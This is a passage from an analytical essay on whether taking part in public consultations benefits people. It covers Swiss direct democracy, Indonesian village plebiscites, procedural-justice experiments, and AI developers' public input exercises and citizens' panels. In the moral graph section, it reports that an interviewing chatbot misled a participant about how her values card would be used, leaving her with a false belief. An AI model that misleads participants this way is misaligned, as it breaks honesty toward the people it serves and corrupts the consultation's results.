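Frey and Stutzer then adjusted for age, health, income, employment and other characteristics. In this analysis, foreigners also benefit a little from living where citizens have strong rights, and about two thirds of the total benefit to citizens is procedural. To show the size of this procedural benefit, Frey and Stutzer compare Geneva, where rights were weakest, with Basel-Landschaft, where they were strongest. Procedural utility alone makes a citizen of Basel-Landschaft about 9 percentage points more likely than a citizen of Geneva to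 report complete satisfaction with life, which is more than the 6.5-point difference between the top and bottom income groups. However, the 9-point figure comes from multiplying an uncertain estimate by the widest gap in rights in the country. The key coefficient narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (t = −1.75), though it is somewhat stronger in versions that also account for turnout or the number of ballots.

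Taking part made no detectable difference. Frey and Stutzer found that neither average turnout in 45 national ballots nor the number of votes each canton held clearly affected the gap between citizens and foreigners. Among cantons with similar rights, people were slightly less satisfied where there were more ballots, perhaps because those cantons had more disputes. Frey and Stutzer conclude that people value being able to intervene even if they seldom do it. They also note that the turnout result might mislead, because if people who enjoy voting vote and everyone else stays at home, both groups may be equally content.

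### Language as a rival explanation

The cantons with the strongest direct democratic rights are mostly German-speaking, and people in German-speaking Switzerland report higher life satisfaction. Differences in satisfaction between cantons might therefore reflect culture rather than voting rights. Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, examined this possibility with newer data from the Swiss Household Panel and careful controls for language and religion. They found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they controlled for language. They also found no effect within language groups, which is stronger evidence against a benefit from voting rights because language differences cannot affect those comparisons.

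Frey and Stutzer's 2005 analysis adjusts for whether a canton is French- or Italian-speaking, but the adjustment shifts citizens and foreigners in a canton by the same amount. If growing up among German-speaking Swiss makes people more satisfied, or just more willing to give a high number in a survey, it would raise the average for citizens much more than for foreigners, many of whom grew up elsewhere. The double subtraction would then give Δv + Δc, where Δc is the cultural difference, with no way to separate the two. The gap could also widen in German-speaking cantons if foreigners there found the local language harder to learn and felt less at home.

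A modest benefit could easily go undetected in these data, so failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, report a correlation of 0.82 between the strength of a canton's formal rights and its linguistic culture. Only about a third of the variation in rights is therefore independent of language (1 − 0.82² ≈ 0.33), and there are only 26 cantons. Other things being equal, controlling for language makes the estimated effect of rights about 1.75 times as uncertain.

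Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter also analysed a 2006 survey in which 5,565 people rated their satisfaction with their lives and with the way democracy works in Switzerland. They tried twelve combinations of controls and measures of direct democracy, and none showed a substantial positive effect on life satisfaction. Satisfaction with democracy tended to be higher in cantons that held more ballots. An increase from one ballot a year to twelve, roughly the range among the cantons, was associated with a rise of 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This finding is tentative because the 90% credible interval clearly excluded zero in only two of the six relevant models.

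People who were one point more satisfied with democracy were only 0.08 points more satisfied with life. If that were a causal effect, which Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter doubt, eleven extra ballots a year would raise life satisfaction by about 0.04 points. Foreigners in the survey were almost half a point more satisfied with Swiss democracy than citizens were, but almost half a point less satisfied with their lives. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that foreigners are less happy because they are excluded from politics. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter suggest that foreigners think more highly of Swiss democracy because they don't take part in it.

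### Village votes in Indonesia

Assigning the process at random removes the concern that language or culture explains the results. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, did this in 49 Indonesian villages that were applying for money from a national development programme. Each village had to propose one general project and one that only women could choose, both small public works such as a road or a water supply.

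In 32 of the villages, people chose projects at meetings, as was normal in the programme. About 48 people came to a typical meeting, out of an average village population of 2,200, and most of them were officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups. In the other 17 villages, Olken replaced the meetings with plebiscites. Every adult could vote, using a ballot paper that pictured each candidate project, and on average 807 people did, or 79% of those eligible. In both sets of villages, small local meetings proposed the candidate projects.

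The plebiscites made almost no difference to the type of general project that villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 59% of these projects in villages that voted and 61% in villages that held meetings, while water and sanitation made up 12% and 13%. Villagers' opinions changed much more, according to Olken's interviews with about five people in each village after the choice. Across the two projects, plebiscites raised the share who said that the project matched their wishes by 21 percentage points and the share who expected to benefit from it by 18. Overall satisfaction with the programme rose by 13 points, and the share who said they would contribute labour, money or food to building the project rose by 17. Opinions of the village head and Indonesia's president did not change, so the vote hadn't simply made people feel better about government in general.

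This comes close to changing p while holding x fixed. Random assignment also means that the villages that voted should not differ systematically from the others in wealth or culture. The results for the women's project give further support, because only women could vote on it and only women became more satisfied, although men would have to live with the result too. Olken also adjusted for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's part of the village, and whether it was the respondent's favourite on the list. Between 67% and 84% of the effect remained, depending on which of six measures of satisfaction he used.

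Plebiscites did change the outcome somewhat, though, moving general projects towards more central and less populous parts of the village and women's projects towards poorer ones. With so few villages, Olken could also have missed moderate changes in the type of project. And some villagers may have received promises in exchange for their votes. One village head persuaded the residents of one neighbourhood to vote for another's project by promising to lobby for an extra road for them later. People in plebiscite villages were 34 percentage points more likely to report that someone had lobbied them, but hardly anyone reported receiving gifts or money. Olken thinks participation is the more likely explanation but does not rule out side-deals.

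Even after all the adjustments, people in plebiscite villages were about 8 points more likely to say they would use the project, which is hard to explain as a benefit of process alone. Better information may explain it, because villagers who could vote were 19 points more likely to know which general project had won and where it would be. Another possible explanation is that people think better of something they helped to choose, in which case the process changed u(x) as well as v(p).

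The study has other limits that matter for AI exercises. Olken compared a public vote with a meeting of representatives, and the difference might have been larger if he had compared the vote with a private decision by one official. The interviews took place before anything was built, and only about a quarter of the proposed projects were later funded, so the goodwill may not have lasted. The effect was also concentrated in poorer villages. The vote raised perceived fairness by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a village near the bottom of the sample's range of household spending, but had essentially no effect in a village near the top.

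### Speaking after the decision

The villagers in Olken's experiment had influence, because their votes determined what the village proposed. The experiment cannot show whether they would have been equally pleased if officials had asked for their opinions and then ignored them. Psychologists have studied that question in the laboratory, where they can offer voice and influence separately.

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave 179 undergraduates a task for which the experimenter set a goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could give it only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some could not give it at all. Students who spoke before the decision gave the procedure and the goal the highest fairness ratings, those who spoke after it gave lower ratings, and those who never spoke gave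 the lowest.

The difference between students who spoke too late to have any influence and students who stayed silent is the benefit of voice by itself. The further increase among students who spoke early presumably comes from the possibility of influence. This fits the study's finding that students' sense of control explained only part of the effect of voice.

The experiment bears on an older disagreement that Frey and Stutzer describe. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued in 1975 that people want to participate because it helps them get better outcomes. Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that people also see a procedure as evidence of their standing in the group. The students seem to have wanted both influence and respect. A desire for influence alone would not explain why they valued speaking after the decision. A desire for respect alone would not easily explain why they preferred speaking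 before it, although asking for someone's opinion too late is also not very respectful.

The students rated fairness shortly after a task with little at stake, so the experiment is better evidence about perceived legitimacy than about procedural utility. It still gives developers a reason to ask for the public's views before they settle a rule, and it suggests that asking afterwards may have some value if the developer is honest about the timing.

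Having a voice can also make people less satisfied. In Folger (1977), *Distributive and Procedural Justice*, subjects worked over several rounds for pay that someone else divided. Only some subjects could tell that person what they thought of the division. When the pay stayed low, subjects with a voice could end up less satisfied than those without one, which psychologists call the frustration effect.

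This probably happens because an invitation to speak raises people's hopes. A worker who can't object may blame her low pay on the rules of the experiment. If she complains every time and nothing changes, she is more likely to conclude that the other person heard her and didn't care. This explanation is compatible with the result of Lind, Kanfer and Earley, whose students were not objecting repeatedly to the same poor treatment. Voice may benefit people until repeated disappointments give them good evidence that nobody is taking what they say seriously.

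### Paying to keep control

Economists have also tried to measure how much people value the right to decide. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) gave subjects the right to choose a project that would affect both their own earnings and another person's. Whoever chose the project also chose how much costly effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely. Subjects could keep the decision or hand it to the other person, and each stated the minimum effort the other person would have to make for her to hand it over. At that minimum, she should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over.

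Both options are lotteries, because each gives her some chance of earning some amount of money. Later in the experiment, subjects put a cash value on these same lotteries, with nobody deciding anything. A subject who cared only about money would have valued the two equally. But most subjects put a higher value on the lottery they would have received by handing over the decision, and the average difference was about 17%. They were therefore willing to give up better prospects to stay in control. Faith in their own judgement does not explain this well, because they could see the chances in each lottery.

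The 17% is the value of having sole control. If that value shrinks in proportion to a person's chance of determining the result, it falls to roughly 0.4% at the 2.5% chance calculated earlier for an evenly divided vote of about a thousand people. A large public vote would then be worth almost nothing to participants if the desire for control were all that mattered.

Each of Olken's villagers had a similarly small chance of deciding the outcome, since about 800 people voted in each plebiscite, but they were much more satisfied than villagers who had no vote. So they probably didn't value the plebiscite for personal control. They may have liked being included, or knowing that the village elite hadn't settled the matter among themselves. An AI exercise could offer either even with thousands of participants, but the money that subjects gave up to keep a decision for themselves doesn't measure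 the value of these benefits.

### How much the outcome matters

Having a say may be good for people but matter much less to them than getting the outcome they want. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) used many experiments, some with hypothetical scenarios and others in the field, to study what makes people willing to accept a decision. Whether the outcome favoured them was by far the strongest influence. The researchers agree that people are more willing to accept a decision if they think the procedure was fair, but argue that governments can do little to increase acceptance by changing procedures.

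Perceived fairness can matter a good deal to acceptance even when better procedures achieve little, because a government can change only the procedure, and the effect on acceptance depends on how much fairer people then think it is. To use invented figures, suppose a public hearing raises the average fairness rating by 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and each extra point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.4 points. The hearing then raises acceptance by only 0.12 points. If getting the preferred outcome raises acceptance by 3 points, no realistic number of hearings will make up for not getting it.

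Olken's figures allow a rough comparison of outcome and process in a different setting. Villagers rated how well the project matched their wishes on a scale from 0 to 1. Having the project in their own part of the village raised this rating by about 0.10, and holding a plebiscite raised it by about 0.05. The outcome mattered about twice as much as the process, even though the question's wording draws attention to the outcome. The work of Esaiasson and colleagues would suggest a larger gap. But the villagers were reporting satisfaction rather than acceptance, and a binding vote open to every adult is a bigger change in procedure than governments usually offer.

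The evidence on acceptance counts against Iason Gabriel's hope that a fair process will reconcile people to AI principles they disagree with. Participants may still benefit, since they can enjoy a discussion and reject its conclusion.

### What carries over to an exercise on AI rules

The Swiss studies concern a permanent right. A citizen who dislikes a cantonal law can start collecting signatures at any time, even if the government objects. Someone who votes on forty statements for a developer gets no comparable power. Frey and Stutzer think rights matter more than voting because people always have them, while voting takes up only a small part of a person's life. If they are correct, a one-off exercise offers only the act of voting, for which they found no benefit. Their results would be more relevant to a developer that let its users force a vote on any rule, but the findings of Sousa-Poza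 and colleagues would still leave the benefit in doubt.

Life satisfaction is also the wrong thing to measure after an online vote. In Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter's survey, even unemployment was associated with a drop of only about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, so a few minutes of voting is unlikely to make a detectable difference. Asking participants whether they found the exercise worthwhile and felt listened to is more likely to reveal a benefit, but a developer shouldn't describe good answers as an increase in well-being.

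Olken's experiment is more encouraging for online votes. He estimates that voting took villagers about ten minutes, while a meeting took three hours. Anthropic's online vote would have taken about seven minutes, and being that short doesn't necessarily make it worthless. But the villagers voted on something they could picture, along with most of their neighbours, and the count settled what the village would propose. Someone voting on an AI rule is alone at a screen, and the developer may disregard the result.

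Men had no vote on the women's project, and Olken found no clear increase in their satisfaction with it. If AI users who aren't consulted respond the same way, consulting a thousand people will please at most a thousand. The comparison isn't exact, because a developer can choose participants who resemble its users, whereas the women did not represent the men. Income is another reason for caution, because plebiscites had little effect on perceived fairness in the better-off villages. Most residents even there were presumably much poorer than the American adults who took part in Anthropic's vote.

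In some respects, the laboratory experiments are closer to an AI exercise than either field study is, because their subjects also had a brief encounter with a decision-maker they might never meet again. The results of Lind, Kanfer and Earley suggest that participants will think an exercise fairer if it takes place before the rule is settled. It is less clear that this benefit will apply online. The students in the experiment could give their views to the person who set the goal, whereas online participants may not know whether anyone will read what they write. If the benefit comes from feeling respected, this uncertainty could remove much of it.

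A single consultation is unlikely to produce Folger's frustration effect, which came from repeated disappointment. The risk is greater for a developer that consults the public on every new version of its rules and never changes anything in response. Participants can't easily tell from a chatbot's answers whether their suggestions had any effect. This may delay their frustration, but it also means they miss the satisfaction of seeing that they made a difference.

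Whether the process or the outcome matters more to participants' well-being will probably depend on the rule being decided. Few people care very much how often a chatbot apologises, so a pleasant process might outweigh losing a vote about it. Some participants will care a great deal about whether a chatbot should refuse to answer political questions, and Esaiasson and colleagues' results suggest that a fair process will do little to reconcile them to losing.

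A developer could test most of this quite cheaply with 1,500 people. It could ask 500 for their views before settling a rule, ask another 500 afterwards, and give the remaining 500 an equally long quiz about chatbots. All of them would then live under the same rule. With groups this large, the developer would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations between any two groups, which is a small effect by the usual standards in psychology. If it asked everyone the same questions again a month later, it would also learn whether any benefit had lasted, which neither Olken nor Lind, Kanfer and Earley could determine.

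## What AI developers asked of the public and what participants reported

Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and the groups they worked with or funded consulted several thousand people about how AI should behave. They published a good deal about what these people wanted from AI and how their answers became rules, but much less about how taking part benefited them. Only one of the four best-known exercises reported participants' opinion of the process as a central result. For the other three, the evidence about benefits is mostly indirect and comes from what participants could say and what organisers did with it.

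### From a typed statement to a line in a constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project held an online vote called Collective Constitutional AI. They told the 1,002 participants that their answers would lead to rules for training a chatbot. According to Huang and colleagues, the voting began with 21 statements written by the organisers, and participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements.

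One participant wrote that AI should be "adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities". Moderators reviewed this and every other contribution, and removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, irrelevant remarks and anything too garbled to understand. They also rewrote some statements. For example, "Never sexually harass" became a full sentence about what the AI should never do to users. About a quarter of the statements, 275, remained after moderation. People whose statements were removed as duplicates lost little, because others could still vote on the same idea, but statements removed for other reasons had no further effect.

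The surviving statements then needed support from people who otherwise disagreed. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted, and Huang and colleagues gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus":

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

If 90% of group A and 80% of group B agree with a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This is just below the effective cut-off of 0.723, so the statement fails, even though 85% of all participants support it if the groups are the same size. No statement could pass unless its average approval across the two groups was slightly above 85%, because the product for any given average is largest when the two shares are equal, and 0.85 × 0.85 is only 0.7225.

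*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, and people who disagreed with a popular principle did have to put up with it. But the threshold was far higher than a majority, and each group had something like a veto. If fewer than 72.3% of group B agreed with a statement, it failed even if everyone in group A supported it.

Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not to reflect how much agreement a rule ought to have. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. They wanted to compare the two documents, and they thought training was more likely to work if the public one was a similar length. This was sensible for the experiment, but it means a statement scoring 0.72 might have become a principle if Anthropic's staff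 had written a slightly longer document. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements that passed moderation fell below the cut-off.

The statement about disabilities passed. The researchers merged it with two similar statements and rewrote them as an instruction to choose the response most accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic's constitution had no such specific principle. When the researchers trained one model on each document, the one trained on the public's document showed less bias in all nine categories they tested. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues think the new principle may be why.

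If so, someone who spent a few minutes at a screen helped to change how a model treats disabled people, which is influence in the full sense. But Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its constitution. More than a year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. So even the organisers could not have told this participant with much confidence what effect she had had.

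### How much one vote counted

With 1,002 participants and only 95 ideas, most people could influence the result only by voting. A single vote mattered more than the number of participants suggests because each person saw only some of the statements. If the 38,252 votes were spread evenly over the 275 remaining statements, each statement would have received about 139 votes, or roughly 70 from each group if the groups were equally large.

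Suppose 63 of 70 people in group A and 56 of 70 in group B agree with a statement, which gives the earlier score of 0.72. If one more person in group B had agreed, the score would have been 0.9 × 57/70 ≈ 0.73, enough to pass. One click could therefore add a principle to the constitution, though it would also push another idea out because the number of ideas was fixed. Participants couldn't know whether their own click was decisive, so this influence can't have given them much satisfaction.

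Selecting for consensus also limits what people can influence. Statements that nearly everyone accepts tend to be vague. For example, the public constitution includes an instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities", and it is hard to see what a chatbot should do differently because of this. Although all participants had the same chance to speak, those with unusual but carefully considered views about political questions were much less likely to change the result.

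There was also little disagreement to begin with. On a typical statement, the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed was about 75 percentage points (for example, 85% agreeing and 10% disagreeing). Huang and colleagues reasonably take this as good news for public input, but it makes the exercise less useful for learning about losers' consent, because few people lost badly on many statements.

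### What nobody asked the participants

Huang and colleagues report no measure of how participants experienced the exercise, such as whether they enjoyed it, felt listened to or thought the process fair. The website had a form for questions and feedback, partly so that people could report a bad experience, and nobody reported one. This suggests that nobody was seriously upset, but it is weak evidence of anything else, because someone who finds an online vote pointless will usually close the tab without writing to the organisers.

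The gap is unfortunate because the two constitutions were fairly similar. About half of their concepts overlapped, the two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with both noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. Apart from the lower bias scores, the specification benefit looks modest. The smaller this benefit is, the more the case for asking the public depends on the benefit to participants, and one question on the last screen would have provided some evidence about that. Outsiders' ratings of the finished constitution can't provide it because they don't show what voting was like for participants.

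Even if the organisers had asked participants how satisfied they were, the answers would have come from a somewhat unusual group. The sample matched American adults on age, gender, income and region, but the organisers admitted only people who said they had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Trials without this filter had drawn too much spam. People who already discuss AI are probably more pleased than most to be asked about it.

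Huang and colleagues do say that researchers need to learn how participating in such processes affects people.

### Wanting to say more and being out of scope

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, working with OpenAI, asked 1,000 Americans which risks from AI deserved priority. Participants chose between two endings to a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public" and could add their own concerns, according to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023).

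The Collective Intelligence Project reports that more than 300 of the 1,000 participants wanted to take part in follow-up conversations beyond what they had agreed to. One told the organisers, "I want to be a voice for the voiceless". Volunteering is better evidence that people want a say than a polite answer to a satisfaction question, because a follow-up conversation takes time. But it doesn't show that the first round benefited them. Some may have volunteered because they enjoyed it, some because choosing between ready-made statements hadn't let them say what they meant, and some for payment. Nearly 700 people did not volunteer, so at most a large minority wanted to continue.

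The organisers supplied more statements than participants did, but participants wrote the five that were most popular at the end. People also went beyond the question. OpenAI was interested in specific risks, but the first two findings in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) are that people want regulation and that they care more about good governance than about particular risks. Giving participants a voice worked well here, because the organisers reported an answer that OpenAI had not exactly asked for.

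The process worked less well for a participant who wrote that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The Collective Intelligence Project quotes this as an example of a statement it "could not action on". Its moderators rephrased or deleted such statements, along with nonsense and insults. Other participants never saw the deleted statements, so neither the people who wrote them nor readers of the final ranking could learn how many others agreed.

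Any consultation needs limits, and people who come to discuss the route of a road can't spend the whole meeting on whether cars should exist. But a developer may call a proposal "not actionable" because it can't carry it out or because it doesn't intend to. Anthropic's moderators removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of doing so. OpenAI could stop building AI, or build less of it, but does not intend to. An organiser can honestly exclude that option by announcing the limit at the start, so that people who object to the whole enterprise know what they are joining. Excluding it afterwards makes the public look more comfortable with AI than it is.

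How much the answers influenced OpenAI is unclear. OpenAI agreed to be what the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* calls a "committed audience", which committed it to listening but not to acting. Andresen (2023), in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, wrote on OpenAI's forum that the list of risks would inform how the company evaluated its models and decided when to release them. She also reported that the organisers saw turning the input into real outcomes as the next challenge. The Collective Intelligence Project accepts that most such processes, including its own, are advisory and create little accountability. That would make them consultation, a middle rung on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation.

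### Rules inferred from rankings

OpenAI's August 2025 collective alignment study asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers to requests on sensitive subjects. A third of the participants lived in the United States. OpenAI wanted their reasoning about particular cases, which it could then compare with its own principles. Participants did not review the Model Spec itself.

To make that comparison, OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They agreed especially on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political material, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

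The 80% agreement rate doesn't measure public approval of the Spec, because people can prefer the answer a rule recommends and still reject the rule when they see it written down. OpenAI also points out that the ranking model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences. The rate is also hard to judge without knowing how often a random ranking would agree, which would be half the time if OpenAI counted pairs of answers.

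OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' written explanations. Staff adopted some proposals, deferred others and decided against others. They weighed what people wanted against risks that participants had no reason to consider, such as large-scale political manipulation under a permissive rule. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to the rules with the most authority in the Spec, so the public was most likely to change the defaults that users can already override.

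OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants, and admits that its interpretation may not match what they meant. For example, a participant who ranked a one-sided political speech last may have thought it dishonest, badly written, or fine for a different audience. Her written explanation helps, but she never saw the proposal that OpenAI drew from it, so she could not object. Participants gave their views on examples and may have influenced the rules, but they were not asked about the rules themselves.

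One limitation OpenAI lists for the study is that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people find those parts harder to interpret. This concern is fair, but a process in which human researchers did all the interpreting would have a similar problem if participants never saw the result. OpenAI's account includes no measure of whether participants found the task worthwhile or fair.

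### Public input in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI released more data from the same study. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own. Other participants never saw these added criteria, so each was rated only by the person who wrote it. After cleaning, the data included about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per request, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the group's dominant views.

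On universal basic income, for example, one criterion in the full collection is that the model should take a clear side, while others are that it should give arguments for and against. In the short version, the model should give pros and cons. The full collection is unusual in publicly preserving views left out of the short version. OpenAI stresses that the criteria are participants' views and not its own.

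For a follow-up test, 685 of the original participants, more than half, returned and ranked new answers to requests they had seen before. The answer that scored higher on the crowd's criteria won a little over 60% of the comparisons. The test would have been a good opportunity to ask participants whether the changes to the Spec matched what they had meant, or whether they were glad to have taken part, but OpenAI asked only about the answers. The number who returned is weak evidence of satisfaction, since people may come back to a research study for the fee.

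The public has had a small and rather unclear role in shaping the documents that now govern the main chatbots. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that many changes to the Model Spec had come from public feedback, which it said included feedback forms, public criticism and efforts to gather democratic inputs. Because OpenAI grouped these together, readers cannot tell how many changes came from people it had deliberately consulted and how many from users who complained. Anthropic did not ask the general public about its January 2026 constitution, although it had shown in 2023 that it could train a model on a constitution the public had helped write.

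### The study that asked about the process

At least one of the teams that OpenAI supported after its 2023 call for democratic inputs asked participants what they thought of the process. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 Americans who matched the population on age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished the process within 15 minutes.

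Participants first chose one of three requests to a chatbot, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do his homework, or someone asking about the weapons used in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Another chatbot then interviewed them about what mattered in answering the request, steering them away from slogans and towards choices they had made in their own lives. It summarised what they valued on a "values card", which they could edit. Finally, they read three short AI-written stories about people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether each person had become wiser. The researchers linked two values when most participants agreed that one was wiser in a given situation. They called the resulting map of 85 values and 100 links a moral graph.

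Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants "felt well represented by the process". About 70% agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% that they had gained respect for the other participants. Participants answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the top two points as agreement.

The researchers also give a figure of 89% for fairness, but they describe it in three ways:

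| Where it appears | What 89% of participants did |
|---|---|
| Summary | Thought the final moral graph was fair, even if others hadn't voted their value the wisest |
| Main results | Agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph |
| Appendix | Endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, among those whose value had lost |

These are different findings, because someone can think her own value is in a fair position without having an opinion of the whole graph. The researchers showed her only her value and two neighbours. The claim in the appendix is the most surprising, because people who come to prefer the winning value have changed their minds and are no longer losers. If participants judged only their own value's position, the result is closer to losers' consent, but it also includes winners, for whom the question was easy. The description in the main results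 is the most detailed and probably the safest to rely on.

Participants can also feel represented without quite being represented. Klingefjord and colleagues reproduce the interview with a participant who wrote that the girl in the first request would be "committing murder". After several questions about her faith, the chatbot produced a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that this would encourage people to follow false religions. The chatbot replied that her card would not guide conversations with all users and that the process concerned how ChatGPT would treat her personally. She accepted the card for fellow Christians only, and the chatbot thanked her and submitted it.

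The chatbot's statement was misleading, because the study's purpose was to combine everyone's values into a single target for training a model. Under the highest-ranked value in her part of the graph, ChatGPT should consider a user's own relationship with their faith and conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a success in getting past ideology, and many people would prefer that value to hers. But her opinion about abortion and her condition about other religions had disappeared. If she later reported in the survey that she felt well represented, that may have been partly because she had a false belief about what would happen to her card.

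The study also comes closest to measuring how participants experienced Anthropic's vote. The team ran two more online votes with 300 Americans each, one repeating Anthropic's question and the other using the request about abortion, and asked participants similar questions afterwards. Participants rated the moral graph higher on every question the team compared. This suggests that people prefer a conversation about their values to clicking on other people's statements. However, the researchers had designed the moral graph themselves, and they chose questions that suit it. For example, a question about whether "your values" came through favours a process that consists of an interview about your values. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the decision method from the effect of the extra attention each person received.

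That attention could account for much of the benefit. Klingefjord and colleagues found that participants came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. This resembles the educational benefit that Mill expected from public service, but a chatbot could provide it in an interview unrelated to setting rules. Researchers could test whether people also value having a say by giving a comparison group the same interview and telling them it was for personal reflection.

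The study did not train a model on the graph, so participants' high ratings of the process can't have come from an improvement in their chatbot. This makes the study more informative about procedural benefit than the researchers intended. But participants believed they might make a difference, because the interview opened by asking them to help decide how ChatGPT should respond. They were like the students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's study who could speak before the experimenter set the goal. The ratings don't show how participants would have felt if they had known that nothing would change.

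### The exercises side by side

| Exercise | Task | Time | Influence | Report back | Experience measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Vote on statements and add some | About 7 minutes (estimate) | Wrote most of the constitution for an experimental model | Published paper and data | None; a feedback form drew no reports of bad experiences |
| OpenAI assembly, 2023 | Choose between pairs of concerns and add some | Probably minutes | Advisory | Published report | Over 300 of 1,000 wanted follow-up conversations |
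| OpenAI collective alignment, 2025 | Rank and explain answers to 5–20 requests | 25–100 minutes, at 5 minutes a request | Some changes to the Model Spec, after internal review | Published article and data; no check of proposals with participants | None reported |
| Moral graph, 2024 | Interview about values, then judge stories | Median 15 minutes | None on a released model | Participants saw where their value ended up | 89.1% felt well represented; 89% thought their value's position fair |

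The best evidence of a good experience comes from the exercise that had the least effect on any chatbot that people use. No one asked the participants who did change a working document how they felt about it, so these exercises cannot show whether influence makes taking part more rewarding. Even with their answers, differences in the task, the time and the people would confound any comparison between rows of the table.

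The moral graph study also differs in showing participants what became of their contributions. In the other exercises, participants could find this out only by coming across the published results and looking for their input there. A developer could easily write to participants and tell them. If it wrote to a random half and then surveyed everyone, it would learn whether people are happier when they know what happened to their input. The answer might well be different for people whose statements the moderators rejected.

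## What members of citizens' panels on AI said about the experience

People who have served on panels about AI mostly speak well of the experience. They describe learning a lot and having respectful conversations with strangers who disagreed with them. Some complain that organisers kept certain topics off the agenda, and some doubt that anyone will act on what they wrote. Developers learned less than this about the participants in most of their online exercises. But much of the evidence from the panels consists of average ratings and short quotations, often published by the organisations that funded or ran them.

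| Panel | Commissioner | Participants | Time | Subject | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford–Meta forum, 2023 | Meta | 1,545 in four countries | One weekend | How chatbots should treat users | Opinions on 38 proposals |
| Taiwanese assembly, 2024 | Ministry of Digital Affairs | 447 | One afternoon | False information and deepfakes | Opinions on policy options |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | Foreign ministry | 60 | Spread over three months | AI policy in the EU | Nine key messages |
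| Snohomish County assembly, 2026 | County council | 29 or 40 | Three weekends, about 40 hours | The county's own use of AI | 35 recommendations |

### Three weekends in Snohomish County

The most detailed account of serving on a panel comes from Snohomish County in Washington State. In July 2025 its council voted 3–1 to hold a civic assembly on how the county government should use AI, according to *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper HeraldNet. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly. Its director says her team mailed 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and carers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. The German publisher Mehr Demokratie quotes her in *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article it says it wrote with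 the help of AI.

The organisers chose members from the people who replied so that the group resembled the county's population. They provided childcare and paid each member $500, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), a public radio report. The work took roughly 40 hours, according to National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*. That comes to about $12.50 an hour, which is below the state's minimum wage, so money alone probably doesn't explain why people took part.

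Sources differ on how many people took part. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that 40 residents began work on the weekend of 2 May, and *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an event notice from the think tank New America, also gives 40. KNKX gives 29, as does Sanford's (2026) *Cascade PBS reporting prompts “Civic Assembly” in Snohomish County*. The final vote fits 29 better, because one proposal received 79%, which is 23 votes out of 29, while no whole number of votes out of 40 rounds to 79%. If 40 people did start and 11 dropped out, the interviews on the last day missed the members most likely to have been unhappy.

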